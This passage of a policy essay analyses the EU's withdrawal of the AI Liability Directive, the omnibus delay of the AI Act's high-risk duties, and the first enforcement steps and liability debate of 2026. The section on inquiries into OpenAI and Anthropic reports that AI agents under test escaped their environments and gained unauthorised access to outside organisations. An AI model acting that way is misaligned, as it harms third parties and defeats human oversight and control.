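Virkkunen answered JURI's questions on 9 April. According to Kroet's *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, Virkkunen told MEPs that the directive would not have produced uniform rules, because "member states implement the rules in different ways", and that she preferred regulations, which apply directly across the EU. She also said that the EU should fully implement the AI Act and simplify its existing digital rules before proposing anything new.

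Virkkunen was right that a directive leaves differences between countries. This one would have left more than most, since it changed only some rules of evidence and did not define fault or recoverable damage. But withdrawing it leaves all the existing differences in place. For example, if courts in one country could order a software company to hand over its training records and courts in another could not, the directive would have given both at least a minimum power to do so, even if the two countries wrote their laws differently. If uniformity was the aim, the obvious answer was to turn the proposal into a regulation, as Parliament's researchers had recommended seven months earlier, but the Commission did not propose one. It had also accepted a directive for product liability, where the same objection applies.

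Lawyers disagree about how much harm the 27 regimes do. Peter Craddock, a partner at the law firm Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP that victims of AI discrimination still have recourse under national law and that differences between countries do not usually lead to "massive differences in terms of outcome". Frattone, writing on Verfassungsblog, maintains that they lead to significantly different outcomes. She contrasts a 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which treated a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret, with a 2020 ruling by a court in The Hague against an automated system for detecting welfare fraud. The two cases show how differently courts can approach opaque software, but one concerned a private company and the other a government, so they do not prove that the same claimant would win in one country and lose in another. Proving that would require comparable lawsuits,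 and few people have brought any.

The argument for applying the AI Act first has some merit. For providers of high-risk systems, the directive's presumption of causation depended on breaches of certain duties in the Act, and in April 2025 nobody had experience of how companies would comply with those duties or how authorities would interpret them. But lawmakers could have kept negotiating the directive while they watched how the Act worked, because the directive was unlikely to take effect first. Parliament did not plan to vote until February 2026, negotiations with the Council would have followed, and member states would then have had two years to adopt national laws. Courts could hardly have applied the directive before 2028, whereas most of the Act's high-risk duties were at that point due to apply in August 2026.

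Lagodinsky told the same hearing that he was "very puzzled" by the reasons for the withdrawal and that the Commission should have consulted Parliament and the Council. The Commission replied in July that it had considered their views and confirmed its decision. Its spokesperson said it would draw lessons from the earlier negotiations and remained committed to "a balanced and fair regulatory environment" for AI.

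### Whether American pressure caused it

The suspicion that the Commission gave way to Washington rests mainly on timing. Vance attacked European regulation in Paris on 11 February and met von der Leyen there, and the list of withdrawals appeared within hours. Voss, the rapporteur, called the decision a "sudden U-turn". He had begun consulting industry on the scope of the rules that same month, so he seems not to have expected the withdrawal, which would fit a late addition to the list. Benifei said a week later that pressure was coming "not only" from industry "but also from global allies".

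The Commission denied that it had dropped the directive under pressure from Trump. TechCrunch's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump* reports that Virkkunen told the *Financial Times* on 14 February that the purpose was to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy. The official reason was that no agreement was foreseeable, and in April she gave JURI a third reason, the defects of directives. These explanations are compatible, because the Commission had said in the work programme that it judged pending proposals both by its new priorities and by their chances of adoption. But in the entry for this directive, it cited only the chances of adoption.

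The proposal was probably in trouble before Vance spoke. Złotowski's draft opinion dates from January, and the Council had barely started work on the proposal after more than two years. The Commission's Competitiveness Compass had made simplification a general goal on 29 January. European as well as American companies were asking for fewer rules. The two EU laws that Vance complained about in his speech concerned online platforms and data protection, not liability. Officials are unlikely to have drawn up a list of 37 proposals, with reasons for each, in one afternoon, though they could have added a single proposal to it.

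Voss, who did not blame Vance, told the IAPP that the explanation for the withdrawal "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists", who feared being held accountable for the harm their systems caused. This lobbying is hard to separate from American pressure, because many of the largest companies concerned are American and their government was making similar demands. Frattone accepts that US opposition may have influenced the Commission but notes that the directive's prospects were already poor.

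Her view is the most plausible. The proposal had few active supporters in the Council and strong opponents in Parliament, so the Commission could easily give it up, whether to please Washington, to please industry or to reduce its backlog. American pressure may have affected the timing, but nobody has produced a document showing that it caused the decision, and it is not publicly known whether von der Leyen and Vance discussed liability. Dated drafts of the list could show whether the directive was on it before the summit.

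### The lawsuits

Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, tried to obtain such evidence by sending the Commission several requests for documents. They concerned the withdrawal of the liability directive and of a proposed regulation on standard-essential patents, which cover technology that products must use to meet a technical standard. On 22 July he announced that he was suing the Commission for lack of transparency. MLex's *EU lawmaker sues European Commission over AI liability, patents bills withdrawal* (2025) reports that he pointed to the meeting between von der Leyen and Vance. In *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, Kroet quotes him as saying that his requests gave the Commission an opportunity "to clear up such rumours", but that it delayed them instead. The delay could reflect a wish to hide something, but it could also reflect ordinary slowness,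 as the Commission received 6,434 initial requests for documents that year.

Wölken went to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The European Commission's *Report on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026), its annual account of how it handles such requests, lists three cases that he brought in 2025. The court decided none of them that year, and no ruling has been reported since. At least one, filed on 26 September, concerns the patents file. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal for regulation* reports that Wölken's side alleges two failings: the Commission refused access by citing an ongoing decision-making process although it had already withdrawn the proposal, and it did not identify and keep all the relevant documents.

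He has some chance of winning. In 2025 the General Court gave six judgments in disputes with the Commission over access to documents, and it annulled the Commission's decision at least in part in five of them. But a victory would entitle him at most to documents and would not restore the directive. The Commission may also have no record of what von der Leyen and Vance discussed.

Parliament as an institution also sued, but only over the patents proposal. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 14 November 2025* (2026), it asked the Court of Justice in November 2025 to annul that part of the July decision, arguing that the Commission had ended the legislative procedure without good grounds and had failed to explain its decision. Agence Europe's *European Parliament confirms its request for opinion from Court of Justice* reports that MEPs confirmed the lawsuit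 by 334 votes to 294.

The same complaints could have applied to the AI Liability Directive, but Parliament was in a weaker position to make them. It had adopted a position on the patents regulation in February 2024 but none on AI liability, and the only committee to have voted on the directive had asked for its rejection.

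## The delayed AI Act, its first enforcement and the return of the liability debate, November 2025 to December 2026

The AI Liability Directive had never become law, so the Commission removed no existing protection by withdrawing it. The AI Act was a harder test of the charge that Europe was abandoning safety regulation, because its duties were already law. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of the most important duties.

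### The Digital Omnibus on AI

An "omnibus" is a package that amends several EU laws at once, and the Commission has used a dozen of them in its simplification programme. The Digital Omnibus on AI dealt mainly with high-risk systems. The Commission's main reason for delaying the rules for these systems was that the technical standards were late. The Act states many duties in general terms, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", without giving a figure for hiring software or a medical scanner. Standards supply the detail, and the law presumes that a company complies if it follows them. Without standards, a company has to guess what a regulator will accept.

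The Commission originally wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council instead made those deadlines the fixed start dates, which gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start.

In June 2026 Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 MEPs, more than a quarter of those taking part, abstaining. The text became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. In its press release, Parliament said the aims were to prevent legal uncertainty and help companies comply, while "maintaining the law's main provisions and risk-based approach".

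| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
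| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

Banks, which use high-risk AI to decide on credit, were among those that welcomed the delay, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. From August, they still had to tell customers when a chatbot was answering them.

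The postponement has a lasting effect because the high-risk duties generally do not cover a system that is already on the market when they start, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Hiring software that a vendor launches in early 2027 and never significantly redesigns could therefore stay exempt for good. The delay would also have weakened the AI Liability Directive if it had survived, since part of the directive relied on these duties.

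### Lighter duties and a new ban

*EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes for the European research project ALFIE, describes the main changes the omnibus also made to companies' obligations. Small firms can submit simpler technical documentation, and the required quality-management system can be proportionate to a firm's size. Companies must support their staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Act now requires less where other product-safety laws already give equivalent protection, so machinery makers, for instance, no longer face two overlapping sets of rules.

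The new text also clarifies which AI counts as a safety component of a product, and so as high-risk. AI used only for convenience, optimisation or quality control does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A factory camera that detects scratched parts would normally not count, but one that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close would. This distinction seems sensible, and most of the other changes reduce paperwork more than protection.

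One change could help people like the rejected job applicant by allowing providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. A vendor cannot easily find out whether its software marks down minority applicants if it does not know which applicants belong to a minority. Providers may process such data only if strictly necessary, and they must pseudonymise it, limit access to it, delete it after use and document their reasons.

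Lawmakers also made the Act stricter in places. They added a ninth ban, on AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without the consent of the person shown, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. They also gave the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, wider powers over those models and some large services.

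### Retreat or reprieve

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP MEP who co-led Parliament's work on the omnibus, promoted it as a way to cut bureaucracy and help start-ups. Some Social Democrats defended it too. Kristian Vigenin, their negotiator in the civil liberties committee, said the deal had protected the Act's main aims, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Duma's *Европейският парламент одобри гаранции за защита на гражданите* (2026).

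Some civil society organisations considered the package a retreat from consumer and human rights. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, said the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". Large technology companies and many European businesses had lobbied for simpler rules and more time. The chief executives who asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause of key duties got a 16-month delay for stand-alone high-risk systems, a one-year delay for AI inside products and no delay for general-purpose models.

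By contrast, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave Brussels more time.

Raposo and Vranken want different things, but her reading of the text counts against his description of it. If the high-risk duties survive largely intact, the EU has postponed them without abandoning them. But for people treated unfairly by hiring or credit software before December 2027, the delay has much the same practical effect as abandoning the duties. A second postponement would be harder to defend, because by then the EU would have had more than three years since adopting the Act to produce the missing standards.

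### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The part of the Act that matters most for advanced AI kept to its timetable, although providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that independent experts had drafted. Signing is voluntary, but following the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

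One commitment in the safety chapter covers how companies organise themselves to manage risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that under this commitment a provider must define and assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, a supervisory board would oversee how the company handles risk, named executives would be responsible for their models' risks, a risk officer would support and monitor them, and internal auditors would check that the arrangement works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

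The study concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification, and it turns them into a checklist. The Commission published the study in October 2026, more than a year after the duties began to apply. Companies had therefore been working with an unclear text, much like the makers of high-risk systems who were waiting for standards, but in this case the EU let the duties start anyway.

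### Inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

For the first year, nobody could enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, investigate suspected breaches and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The first requests for information went out about three weeks later, according to Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). They asked companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about their safety practices and compliance with the Act.

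During tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to four outside organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. At the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent the two companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," she said. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office acted after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

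Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, a question Euronews raised when it broke the news in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But it also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

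The broader reading better suits the purpose of these rules, since a model that can break into other companies' systems is dangerous before anyone sells it. But the exemption is worded broadly, and no court has interpreted it. The companies would have a weaker defence if the models involved were already on sale at the time of the tests. Scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use, which suggests they do not consider the present rules sufficient.

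By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to Bloomberg's sources, and could open them that month or in January. It wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any EU-based organisation. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

These steps are the best evidence against the charge of abandonment. The Commission began using its new powers against American companies within weeks, while the US government was hostile to European technology regulation. But a request for information is a small burden on a company, and the AI Office has not yet fined anyone under the Act. Voss, who had been rapporteur for the AI Liability Directive, is dissatisfied with the enforcement so far. Uuk says Voss has criticised companies for not doing enough to avoid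 losing control of their models, and the Commission for failing to keep pace with AI.

### Von der Leyen on the risks of AI

Von der Leyen had also changed her tone. In Paris she had mentioned forecasts of near-human reasoning without drawing any conclusion about safety. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, she warned that more capable models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible", and she mentioned agents escaping from their environments and the growing dangers of models that improve themselves. She said that the heads of the most advanced companies were saying it was time to slow down on such models, and that Europe should be equally clear. She called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*).

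She mostly promised talks. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting of the main frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, to discuss how Europe can support their efforts to "pace the frontier". It also lists cooperation with like-minded countries on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Uuk found her unusually direct about the risks but regretted the lack of clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for systems that nobody can show to be under meaningful human control.

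Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute was unhappy that the rhetoric of Anthropic's Dario Amodei had been "copied almost wholesale". Earlier that month, Amodei had called for pacing frontier AI development. He also wanted outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of this had already become law in Europe in August 2025. That is truer of the evaluations than of the exemption, which the AI Act does not contain.

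In the same speech, published as the *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen also said the Commission's 12 omnibus proposals were reducing administrative burdens by around €17 billion a year. She asked member states for a pact against "gold-plating", their habit of adding national requirements to EU rules. As in Paris, she defended the AI Act and promised less bureaucracy, but she now said much more about what the Act was supposed to prevent. In October the Council agreed its position on another omnibus, which would make it easier to use personal data to train AI.

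### The return of the liability debate

The summer's incidents also revived the question of who pays when AI causes harm. In Dublin, Virkkunen said repeatedly that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act, disagreed. He told Tech Policy Press that the Act is not a general system of civil liability, because a fine can punish a company without compensating anyone. He argued that with the directive gone, victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, especially when a system makes decisions autonomously.

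Benifei is right about compensation, because an organisation that lost money in an intrusion would have to sue under national law. Virkkunen's position is also hard to reconcile with her argument in April 2025 that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing new liability rules. Seven months later the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules, so following that sequence would now mean waiting until at least 2028 to propose liability rules.

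MEPs discussed AI liability on 22 October in a debate on global AI governance. The Maltese Social Democrat Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the AI liability directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the legislation back. Van Sparrentak, who had opposed the withdrawal in 2025, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She said that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovative, and hold the manufacturer liable. She also told the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please President Trump.

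Her comparison works better for some harms than for others. If defective software injures someone, the revised Product Liability Directive will treat its maker much like the maker of the charger. But only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company hacked by an agent during a laboratory test cannot.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have offered such a company little more. A general-purpose model under test is not normally a high-risk system, so the company would have had no right to disclosure and would still have had to prove the developer's fault. Van Sparrentak therefore has good reason to ask for a new law instead of the old draft. Uuk also believes the incidents have exposed gaps that leave people and European businesses without full protection when large companies' experiments go wrong.

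Kokalari said the Greens and Social Democrats were living on "a completely different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. She argued that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook, parts of which were not yet in force. Her own omnibus had postponed most of those parts. Her argument is a fair reason for caution about new duties, but it does not address Benifei's point about compensation.

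The dispute divided von der Leyen's majority, which includes both the Social Democrats and Kokalari's EPP, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The EPP was also divided internally. In the same debate, Voss proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market, a duty to report incidents, and liability requirements. The general idea also had some support from industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

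Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, replied that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The Commission had returned to its original explanation, that no agreement was in sight, but now placed the responsibility mainly on national governments.

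### The 2027 work programme

The Commission's next plans gave supporters of a liability law little encouragement. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, opens with a list of recent threats that includes "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems". Its chapter on prosperity and competitiveness promotes AI through a planned blueprint for industrial AI in five sectors, including health and defence, and support for chips, data and computing power. It also promises to look for ways to simplify digital law further, but proposes no liability rules for AI. According to Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026), Politico described the programme as a more limited agenda centred on competitiveness, less regulation and economic security.

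On 12 November, meanwhile, Parliament adopted a resolution calling for closer scrutiny of AI in public administration and democratic processes and for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. It passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). The resolution does not bind the Commission. Unless the Commission changes its mind, companies and individuals harmed by AI will have to rely on the revised product liability rules or, where those do not apply, on 27 national laws.
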